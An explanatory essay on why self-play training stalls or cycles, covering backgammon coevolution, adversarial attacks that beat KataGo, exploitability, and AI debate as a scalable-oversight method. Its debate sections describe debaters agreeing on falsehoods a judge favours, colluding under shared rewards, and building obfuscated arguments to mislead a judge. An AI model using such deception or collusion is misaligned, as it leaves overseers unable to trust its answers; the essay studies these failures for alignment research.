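In Go, players place stones on a board to surround territory, and the higher score wins. Black moves first, so White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate. Komi is usually 6.5 or 7.5. Scores on the board are whole numbers, so the half point rules out a tie. Under some rules a game can still end without a winner if the position keeps repeating, but this is rare.

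The half point also means the smallest possible lead is a win. A player who finishes half a point ahead receives the same reward as one who finishes 50 points ahead. A single extra point can therefore decide a game of Go, while a slight advantage in chess usually leads only to a draw, so a small improvement in chess play often doesn't change the reward.

Self-play in Go kept improving programs far beyond human level. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, learned the game without human examples. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It reached the level of a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, after 21 days and had surpassed every earlier version by day 40. However, even superhuman Go programs have weaknesses, so self-play can miss mistakes when its games produce winners rather than draws.

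Komi cannot preserve the signal indefinitely either. If ties are impossible, the same colour would win every game between two perfect players, and each side's reward would be as uniform as in a run of draws. The half point removes the wide range of positions in which small errors don't change the result, but two perfect players would still have nothing left to learn from each other.

### What carries over to debate

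In board games, the rules determine the result exactly, so a chess game scored as a draw is certain to be one. The result of perfect play from the starting position is also fixed, and better play generally brings actual results closer to it. A draw rate that rises with thinking time is therefore evidence that perfect play in chess leads to a draw.

A debate verdict is an opinion about which side argued better, so training on it resembles training on a game with changed rules. AlphaZero learned both ordinary chess, where stalemate is a draw, and a variant where stalemate is a win. Debaters whose judge prefers long arguments will likewise learn to argue at length. As they improve, their results should approach the value of the game as that judge scores it, which need not favour the correct answer. If two debaters agree more often when they have more time to think, their agreement may reflect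 what the judge will accept rather than what is true.

Debate comes closest to having an exact referee when the argument narrows to a claim the judge can check reliably. Such a claim is like a position in the checkers database, whose value doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the checkers proof also covered every reply that could have changed the result, while a debate follows only the line the two debaters chose.

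Paired games can be useful in debate for a different purpose. Chess developers want to compare the players, so they use the second game to cancel the effect of the opening. In a debate with assigned sides, the experimenter wants to learn about the answers, so the debaters can swap sides for a second debate. If the same answer wins both times, it probably didn't win because one debater was more skilled. The answer may be correct, or the judge may find it easier to believe.

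## Can self-play stall before either side plays well?

Perfect play in checkers ends in a draw, but two weak players can also draw every game and stop improving. Researchers ran into this problem with programs that taught themselves board games, decades before anyone trained language models by self-play.

### Backgammon and the "mediocre stable state"

Early self-play programs tended to develop odd strategies that lost to experts. Then in 1992 Gerald Tesauro used self-play to train a neural network for backgammon, and later versions of his program, TD-Gammon, played at world-class level. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that much of this success was due to backgammon itself. They tested this by replacing Tesauro's learning method with about the simplest one possible.

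Pollack and Blair's network started with all 3,980 parameters at zero. In each generation, a copy with small random changes played the current champion, using each set of dice rolls twice with the order of play reversed the second time. If the copy won clearly (at first, three games out of four), the champion's parameters moved 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied that his 1992 networks had done substantially better against the same opponent. The learning method evidently mattered, but even a crude one had made considerable progress in backgammon. Pollack and Blair wanted to explain why self-play so often failed elsewhere.

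Pollack and Blair describe learning as a second game played on top of the one being learned. A teacher tries to expose a student's weaknesses, and the student tries to avoid correction. In self-play, near-identical players fill both roles. The champion keeps its parameters unless the challenger beats it, so it can do well in the second game by keeping to positions where the challenger is unlikely to find a weakness. In chess, for example, it could aim for draws or always play in one style. Pollack and Blair call the result a mediocre stable state, an equilibrium of the learning game that persists even though better strategies exist in the original game. They also call it collusion, but neither player needs to plan it, because training preserves any weakness that escapes correction.

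Suppose a player can choose between a quiet opening that always leads to a draw, scored as 0.5, and a sharp attack. A player who has practised the attack wins 70% of games with it, a beginner wins 30%, and both lose the rest. A learner that tries the attack a few times averages about 0.3, so training makes the attack rarer. Soon both copies play only the quiet opening and draw every game. Neither gets the practice that would make the attack score better than a draw, and an outsider who has practised it would beat either of them 70% of the time.

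Banning draws would not be enough to prevent a stall. Pollack and Blair note that the players could take turns throwing games with bad early moves. Each would win half the games, but the results would depend on whose turn it was to lose.

Backgammon may avoid this because the dice push games into positions that neither player chose, which makes it hard to keep to a narrow style. Throwing a game is also difficult, since early mistakes rarely give the opponent an easy win. Pollack and Blair measured this by taking positions from the final champion's games against itself and playing each one out with 200 different sequences of dice rolls. While the two sides' pieces still had to pass each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%, so a good or bad move could still change the result. Dice alone don't guarantee such reversals, since an early lead in property tends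 to grow in Monopoly. The explanation is a conjecture, because Pollack and Blair did not test whether training stalls in a version of backgammon with fewer reversals.

### Disengagement, when one side wins everything

Pollack and Blair's method belongs to a family called coevolution, which selects programs by how well they do against other evolving programs. Many coevolution experiments use two populations with different roles, such as attackers and defenders. If every attacker beats every defender, all the attackers have the same score, and so do all the defenders. Selection can then no longer favour the better programs in either population, which researchers call disengagement.

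Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, studied it with a game called Counting Ones, whose players are strings of binary digits. In a simplified version, each string has 100 digits and the one with more ones wins. Suppose the populations are as follows:

| Population | Ones in each string | Wins against the other population |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 88, 90, 92 | 3 out of 3 for every string |
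| Weak | 28, 30, 32 | 0 out of 3 for every string |

The string with 92 ones has no advantage over the string with 88, so selection is now random, but mutation continues. Flipping a random digit in a string with 90 ones removes a one 90% of the time and adds a one 10% of the time, for an average loss of 0.8 ones. In a string with 30 ones, the same mutation adds 0.4 ones on average. The strong population therefore gets worse until the two populations' scores overlap and the weak population wins some contests. Cartlidge and Bullock warn that near-optimal populations are likely to degenerate during disengagement.

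A language model trained by reinforcement learning has no random mutation, so equal rewards stop its training without necessarily undoing what it has learned.

The signal weakens well before one side wins everything. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show this with the Elo model used for chess ratings, in which the chance of winning is

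p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × rating difference))

where α is a positive constant. A small gain in rating raises p in proportion to αp(1 − p), which contains the same p(1 − p) as the variance of win-or-lose rewards. The effect is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99.

Pollack and Blair saw the same pattern when they trained backgammon players against fixed opponents. Learning was fast against a weak opponent until the learner began to win most games, and slow against a strong one until the learner's chance of winning approached one half. The current champion was a better training opponent than any of the fixed ones.

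### Cycles in which every version beats the last

Rock-paper-scissors shows how self-play can keep changing a player without improving it. Suppose the first version of a player always chooses rock. Training against it produces a version that always chooses paper, then one that always chooses scissors, and the third update brings back rock. Every version draws against a copy of itself, beats the version before it and loses to the one before that.

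Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of game. In a transitive game, every player has a rating and the result depends on the difference between ratings, so a player that beats the latest version also beats all the weaker ones. In a cyclic game, each player's losses to some opponents cancel its wins against others. They prove that every game in a broad class of symmetric zero-sum games is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play is based on the assumption that beating the latest version is progress overall, which is guaranteed only when the game is transitive.

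Beating a recent version therefore doesn't prove that a player has improved overall. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the player would win every match against a recent version after each update. Matches against several older versions would reveal the cycle, which is one reason to keep a pool of past opponents.

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) describes the suspected result as a population that "chases its own tail", revisiting old strategies although every step looks like an improvement. Pollack and Blair had found cycles among their backgammon champions. In matches of 1,000 games, the generation 45,000 champion beat the generation 70,000 champion, which beat the generation 85,000 champion, which beat the generation 45,000 champion. Yet later champions generally did better against fixed benchmarks, so a run can contain cycles and still make progress.

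Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Players can use their early moves to send messages while either side could still win, so two strategies can identify themselves to each other and then play out a prearranged result. These results can form any pattern, including a very long cycle. The strategies would be weak, and no serious player would use them.

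Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling, so cycles are common at middling skill and rare near perfect play. Their experiments on nine games supported this shape. If it holds, self-play is most likely to cycle before the players become strong.

### Average play can converge when current play does not

In fictitious play, a method George Brown published in 1951, each player chooses the move that would have scored best against all of its opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in zero-sum games the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium. A player's average strategy is the mixture of all the moves it has played so far.

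Suppose two identical players use this rule in rock-paper-scissors. Both start with rock, and when two moves are tied for best, both switch to the new one. Their moves are then

rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper, paper, paper, …

and continue in blocks of three. After 120 rounds, each player has chosen rock 40 times, paper 41 times and scissors 39 times, which is very close to the equilibrium of one third each. Every round has been a draw. But an opponent who knew the rule could predict every move and win every round.

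Regret links average play to equilibrium. It is the difference between what a player earned and what the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. In this example, the best fixed move would have won one more round than it lost, so the regret after 120 rounds is 1. If the players' total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proved that when identical players use fictitious play in a family of games that generalises rock-paper-scissors, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, however they break ties.

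Current play may never settle down. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, studied an idealised learning rule from evolutionary theory. They proved that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, then from almost every starting point, play repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to where it began. Fiez and Sim (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, found that even average play may fail to converge when the payoffs vary over time in a repeating pattern, including when the equilibrium never changes.

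The distinction matters because developers usually release the latest version of a model. To use the average strategy, they would have to keep the earlier versions and pick one at random for each game, or train a new model to imitate that mixture.

### Superhuman Go programs with a hole in their play

Almost every Go game has a winner, so a stall seems unlikely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) still found ways to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary only on games against it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

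Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule restricting when KataGo could pass, this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

Training a new adversary against the patched program uncovered a more serious flaw. The adversary induced KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about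 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so the three form a cycle. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence against Go becoming nearly transitive at high skill. The spinning-top model could still be right if KataGo is further from the top than its results against humans suggest. In the model's simplest version, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A cycle can then exist only within a layer, so KataGo would be in the same layer as the amateurs.

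In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it then won 47% of games against the May 2023 network when that network searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. One was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. New attackers beat all of them in a large share of games:

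| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers and the programs' strengths differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Most of the attacks were variations on the ring, which human players can easily learn to handle. Another attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move by exploiting an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

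The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, the defender beat nearly all of the earlier attackers. A new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. More search also helped the December 2023 network. The attacker that won 65% of games against it at 4,096 positions per move won 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

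Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely cause of the weakness, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. If both copies wrongly judge a ring to be safe, neither has a reason to attack one, and their games seldom show that it can be captured. The rewards can then vary normally overall but contain almost no information about those positions. The evidence is indirect because Tseng and colleagues did not train a comparable Go program without self-play, though the transformer experiment makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause.

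### Exploitability separates a stall from an equilibrium

Any player scores evenly against a copy of itself, so an even score doesn't show how far the player is from perfect play or how badly it could lose to a different opponent.

The measure that does is exploitability. A best-responding opponent is one that plays the best possible counter-strategy to a particular player. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from the amount a player loses by facing such an opponent, which for one player is

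exploitability = score when both sides play perfectly − score against a best-responding opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, with a draw scored as 0.5, three strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Score against a copy | Score against the best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half rock, a quarter each paper and scissors | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| One third each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

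If both players have zero exploitability, as with the stored checkers solution, they are at an equilibrium. In a stall, at least one player's exploitability is above zero.

Close results between independently built programs can be just as misleading. In the 2016 computer championship for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet any amount they have, the top three programs beat one another by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger forced bet). *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested the second- and third-placed programs, along with older entrants, against a simple exploiter. The exploiter used each program's known strategy to work out which cards the program probably held, and chose its bet by looking only one action ahead. Every program tested lost several big blinds per hand,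 more than the 0.75 a player would lose by folding every hand.

Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding the best response, which means working through every situation an opponent could bring about. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for limit hold'em, a version of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points. No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ and Go about 10¹⁷⁰, so for these games researchers train an attacker instead. The attacker may miss better strategies, so its result is a lower bound on exploitability. If Wang and colleagues' adversary plays each colour equally often, its 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

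A failed attack proves much less, partly because the attacker needs a training signal too. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against several stages of a chess program. An attacker learned to beat an early stage but not the later ones, apparently because it never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. The chess program was still far from perfect, since even with search it couldn't beat Stockfish set above level 5.

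Exploitability can also fail to separate strong players from weak ones. A strong chess program with a single losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a best-responding opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

In debate, an opponent can reply with any statement it can write, so researchers would have to rely on trained attackers there as well. A successful attack is harder to interpret than in Go because a judge decides who wins. The attacker may have found a real error in the debater's argument, or it may have learned to hack the judge. On questions with known answers, researchers can tell these apart by checking whether the attacker also wins against correct answers.

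## If two perfect debaters give the same answer, is it true?

Even two debaters with zero exploitability could agree on a false answer if the judge is easier to convince of it than of the true one. Debate theory is meant to establish when this can't happen. Most of it assumes debaters with unlimited ability, who know the right answer and always find the most convincing argument.

### Agreement was the intended result

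Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that at every equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, each looking for details and counterarguments that the other missed.

Suppose Alaska is the better place for the vacation. If Bob answers "Bali", Alice can answer "Alaska", expose the flaw in Bali and win. Bob does better by answering "Alaska" too, so the debaters agree.

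Irving and colleagues wanted this outcome, so they let the debaters choose their answers to ensure that "no one is forced to lie". They chose not to reward one debater for fooling the judge because nobody can define in advance what that means, and because they did not want to train a model explicitly to deceive. If the central claim holds, agreement means training has succeeded, and the signal about which answer to give disappears because there is nothing left to correct.

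### How a judge can check a count it could not make

The main theoretical support for debate is a theorem about how much a weak judge can decide with help from two perfect debaters. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the example of counting the primes in a very large range. The judge can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test every number in the range.

The method also works on a small range. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half where she is wrong, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until one number is left.

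| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 (prime) | 0 (not prime) |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had said six, she could have given true figures at every step and would have won whichever halves Bob chose, so her best strategy is to tell the truth at the start. Each step halves the range, so a debate about the roughly 10³⁰ numbers with up to 100 binary digits needs only 100 steps and one test.

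The theorem extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues showed that for any such problem there is a fast judge with which perfect play gives the right answer. "Fast" means that the judge's running time also grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

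The proof uses the known result that any problem in PSPACE can be restated as whether Alice can always win a certain debate. She can if there is a statement she can make such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement she can make, and so on, after which a simple check succeeds. The debaters play out the debate, and the judge performs only the final check. With only one debater supplying evidence, a fast judge could settle only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that this class, called NP, is much smaller than PSPACE.

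The theorem makes strong assumptions about the judge and the debaters. It assumes a judge chosen to suit the problem who never makes a mistake in the final check, whereas a human judge has fixed abilities and prejudices. The judge also relies on Bob to dispute the right claims. In the example, the judge never checks Alice's correct claim that there are four primes below 8. If Bob had challenged that claim instead, Alice would have won with a false total. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the theory of debate, notes that the judge must in effect assume that at least one debater is honest.

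Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only" and do not expect practical learning methods to solve every problem in PSPACE. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) add that debaters may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists.

### A model with two answers

With the theorem's judge, truth always wins under perfect play. A human judge may only lean towards the truth, or may lean away from it. The following simplified model is an illustration of what difference this makes:

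- Each debater gives either the true answer or one particular false answer.
- If they give the same answer, each receives 0.5.
- If they give different answers, the debater with the true answer wins with probability q. The winner receives 1 and the loser 0.

Suppose the opponent tells the truth with probability y. The expected rewards are

telling the truth: 0.5y + q(1 − y)

giving the false answer: (1 − q)y + 0.5(1 − y)

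Subtracting the second from the first cancels y and leaves q − 0.5. If q is above 0.5, telling the truth is better whatever the opponent does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. If q is below 0.5, giving the false answer is dominant, even though both debaters know it is false.

The gradient is the direction and rate at which training changes a parameter. Let x be the probability that a debater tells the truth, and suppose training adjusts it through a softmax, the function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the general rule that the gradient on an option's score is the option's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. With two options this becomes

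gradient = x(1 − x)(q − 0.5)

The gradient is zero when both debaters always tell the truth (x = 1) and when neither ever does (x = 0). The table compares a judge that favours the truth (q = 0.8) with one that favours the false answer (q = 0.2). The figures are the same for both judges, and only the direction of learning differs.

| Chance that a debater gives the answer the judge favours | Debates with two different answers | Size of gradient |
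|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.075 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.027 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.003 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

Both runs end with complete agreement and an average reward of 0.5, and in both the favoured answer wins 80% of the disagreements along the way. No record of wins can therefore show whether the debaters have settled on the truth. Researchers have to measure q separately, by taking questions with known answers, assigning one debater to each side, and counting how often the debater defending the correct answer wins.

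A model that has settled on the false answer would also be slow to recover if the judge later improved. If it gives the true answer once in 1,000 attempts and q rises to 0.8, the gradient is 0.0003, about 1/250 of what it would be if the model gave each answer half the time.

Training leads both debaters to give whichever answer wins more often, even if its advantage is small, so the judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether they will agree on the truth. If q is 0.6 on every question, the judge picks the truth in only 60% of disagreements, yet perfect debaters always end up giving the true answer. If q is instead 0.9 on four fifths of questions and 0.3 on the rest, the judge is right in 78% of disagreements, but the debaters end up giving false answers to a fifth of the questions.

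Irving and colleagues' digit game between an honest player and a liar provides such a measurement. Each player named a digit, and then they took turns revealing pixels of the image to a judge, a neural network that could see only the revealed pixels. The player whose digit the judge scored higher won. Both players chose their pixels with a search that tried 10,000 continuations per move, to approximate perfect play. The judge could identify 59.4% of images from six random pixels, but the honest player won 88.9% of six-pixel games.

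The honest player had to beat the best of nine possible lies, and on roughly one image in ten some false digit was more convincing than the true one. On most of those images, players free to choose their answer would have had no reason to stay with the truth. Most of the successful lies involved 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the drawn digit, so an honest player could not disprove an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Irving and colleagues suspect that this restriction is why those lies succeeded.

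Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, proved a similar result for a game in which the debaters know the truth and answer in turn. If they all agree, the debate ends and one of them, chosen at random, gets the credit. Otherwise they present evidence. The evidence is slightly more convincing for one of two answers, and the debate lasts long enough for that edge to outweigh the judge's initial beliefs. Two debaters will both give the answer with the edge, whether or not it is true, even if they would slightly prefer the human to accept the other one.

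With three debaters, the answer with more supporters wins the argument, because the difference in persuasiveness between the answers is too small to outweigh an extra debater. The debaters' preference then decides which answer they all give. Three debaters who slightly prefer the human to be wrong will agree on the false answer even when the true one is easier to argue.

### What makes the truth easier to argue

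Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, asked which questions give the truth an advantage. They call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to a correct answer, and they study this with a simplified game called feature debate. In it, the world is a long list of facts, and the answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater states an answer and then reveals N facts, one per turn. The judge, who can check any fact, calculates the expected answer from the facts revealed. The debater whose answer is closer to this estimate wins by the difference in distance.

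Kovařík and Carey proved that the best opening answers are exactly those that perfect debaters could steer the judge to. If the question depends on at most N facts, where N is the number each debater can reveal, the best answer is the true one, because either debater can reveal every relevant fact. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the best answer can be wrong by as much as the scale allows.

Suppose a factory is safe only if all ten of its valves work, and all ten do. The judge initially thinks that each valve is as likely to work as not. A debater arguing that the factory is safe can reveal one working valve per turn, while the opponent spends every turn on irrelevant facts. The judge's final estimate of the chance that the factory is safe depends on the number of turns:

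| Turns for each debater | Judge's estimate, and both debaters' best answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 100% |
| 9 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Two perfect debaters who know that the factory is safe will both say the chance is 3% if they have five turns each, because one side needs ten facts to make its case and the other needs none.

Other questions keep the judge undecided. If the question is whether an odd number of valves work, revealing nine of the ten leaves the judge's estimate at 50%. If the judge expects most valves to be broken, every working valve a debater reveals reverses a confident opinion, and the last speaker wins. Irving and colleagues proposed asking for the judge's opinion after each statement to detect such swings. They also proposed rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the question can't be settled. A dishonest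 debater can also stall until the debate runs out of time by raising an objection that takes several turns to answer.

Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order of speakers as a test. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. But passing the test proves little. In the factory example, the judge's estimate after five turns is 3% whoever speaks first. The test also requires the debaters to defend different answers, because two debaters with the same answer score evenly in either order.

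If the arguments are independent pieces of evidence that each multiply the judge's odds, the last arguments used limit how much the unused ones could change the verdict. Perfect debaters use their strongest arguments first, so no unused argument is stronger than the last one on its side. Suppose the judge ends at odds of 16 to 1, the last arguments changed the odds by a factor of no more than 1.5, and at most four relevant facts remain. Those facts could reduce the odds by a factor of about five at most, to roughly 3 to 1, so a longer debate would not have reversed the verdict.

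Competition alone does not give the truth an advantage. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) proved in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that a debate with assigned sides always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages give the judge no information about which answer is right. The debaters' payoffs depend only on the verdict, so the same message can be the best choice whether or not it is true. This is a worst-case result, and Chen and colleagues note that it is consistent with experiments in which competitive debate helped the judge. But it means that the truth needs support a liar can't imitate, such as a primality test or a pixel that nobody can fake.

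### When the judge rejects a premise that both debaters accept

A debate focuses on what the debaters dispute, which is a problem when they agree on something that the judge doesn't believe. Suppose the question is whether a bowling ball or a tennis ball lands first when both are dropped together in a vacuum. They land together, but the judge is sure that heavier things fall faster. Bob gives the true answer and argues from the premise that weight makes no difference. Alice also knows the premise is true, but she can answer "the bowling ball" and rely on the judge's disbelief. If Bob can't change the judge's mind in the time available, q is below 0.5, and two perfect debaters will both say "the bowling ball".

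Irving and colleagues raise this worry themselves. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues think the PSPACE theorem suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit debate, but nobody knows whether humans are above that threshold. Their suggested remedies include training judges, choosing better ones, and taking a majority vote of several.

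In the two-answer model, voting makes the reward less noisy, but the debaters settle on the same answer as they would with a single judge. If nine judges decide independently and each favours the truth with probability q, the majority favours it with probability 0.73 when q is 0.6 and 0.27 when q is 0.4. Changing the answer requires moving q across 0.5, for example by teaching the judges some physics.

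Another approach is to let a debater challenge the judge's mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a proposal from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a game in which Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the judge's answers to a limited share, say 1%, of the questions that a debate could reach. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only if she has an argument that would survive any set of judge errors within that limit.

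This protects against false statements but can also defeat true ones. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that Bob might need to replace only the few answers relevant to Alice's case, which could be far fewer than 1% of all questions. The limit is also hard to choose because it should match the judge's real error rate, which researchers can't measure on questions whose answers nobody knows. A rate measured on ordinary questions may be misleading because, as UK AISI notes, trained debaters might steer towards unusual questions, where the judge's errors are concentrated.

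### Would a challenger expose a shared falsehood?

Defenders of debate can reply that perfect debaters would not keep agreeing on a false answer. If both say "Bali" and each receives 0.5, Alice could switch to "Alaska", expose the flaw in "Bali", and receive q on average. If q is above 0.5, she gains by switching, so agreeing on "Bali" is not an equilibrium.

The reasoning is valid, but the reply cannot support the central claim because it assumes that q is above 0.5, which is the point in dispute. In the prime-counting game, q is 1 because a challenger who plays perfectly always defeats a false count. In the bowling-ball example, however, the challenger loses despite knowing and stating the truth.

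In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the challenger needs every bad argument to have a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge why it is bad. A bad defeater must have a defeater of its own, and so on. This may not be enough, because good arguments may have fake defeaters that also convince the judge. If Alice exposes the flaw in Bali and Bob produces a convincing but false rebuttal, she gains nothing. The essay was later edited to acknowledge that if such rebuttals never run out, a human judge can't distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. A quick end to the debate doesn't show which equilibrium the players have reached either, because honest players in the essay's version of the game concede as soon as they can.

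The challenger must also expect a higher reward for speaking up than for staying silent. Suppose the designers encourage consensus by giving each debater a reward of 0.7 for agreeing. If q is 0.6, a debater who abandons a shared falsehood lowers its expected reward from 0.7 to 0.6, so agreeing on the falsehood is an equilibrium even though the judge favours the truth. Kovařík and Carey warn that non-zero-sum rewards can lead debaters to cover for each other. For a similar reason, Irving and colleagues rejected the idea of rewarding both debaters for honesty. The judge has no independent way to recognise honesty, so the debaters could agree on consistent lies.

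Better rules can make the challenger's task easier. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator rules, Bob has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy, but his reply may depend on Alice's strategy in a complicated way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives rules under which Bob can follow one honest procedure against every lie and win with overwhelming probability, while Alice can always defend a correct claim. Honesty is then a dominant strategy for both players. The guarantee also covers each individual question, whereas earlier results allowed errors on a small fraction.

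Such rules lead the judge to a flawed claim small enough to check, but the judge must still recognise the flaw. The challenger must also be able to find the flaw, which a perfect debater can do but a real one may not be able to.

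## What changes when debaters have limited computation and must learn?

A debater with limited computation can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020). The honest debater can only say that the argument has a flaw somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. The debate then ends in a stalemate that looks to the judge like a fair contest.

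### Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. He therefore knows that one of Alice's ten claims is false, but not which one. Each time he challenges a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones. After six rounds there are a million possible ranges, one of which contains a factor, so Bob's guesses lead to it about once in a million debates. In the others, the judge checks a range, finds no factor and sees that Alice was right about that range.

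Barnes and Christiano give a similar example but doubt that it would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that finding a number's factors is much harder than testing whether it has any, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exist. They worry more about arguments without such an obvious warning sign, and they give a general recipe for constructing such arguments.

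Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these two claims is false, because "if A, then F" is false when A is true and, in logic, counts as true when A is false. Nobody who is unsure about A can tell which claim is the false one. Alice can defend each claim in the same way with a new statement. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

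Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every problem they studied. Long correct arguments looked much the same to a judge, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is also right. In one correct argument that they partly mapped out, the largest disagreement over any final claim was whether its probability was about 100% or 96%.

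In the two-answer model, the true answer wins only half of the disagreements if the judge cannot tell these cases apart (q = 0.5), so training does not favour it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

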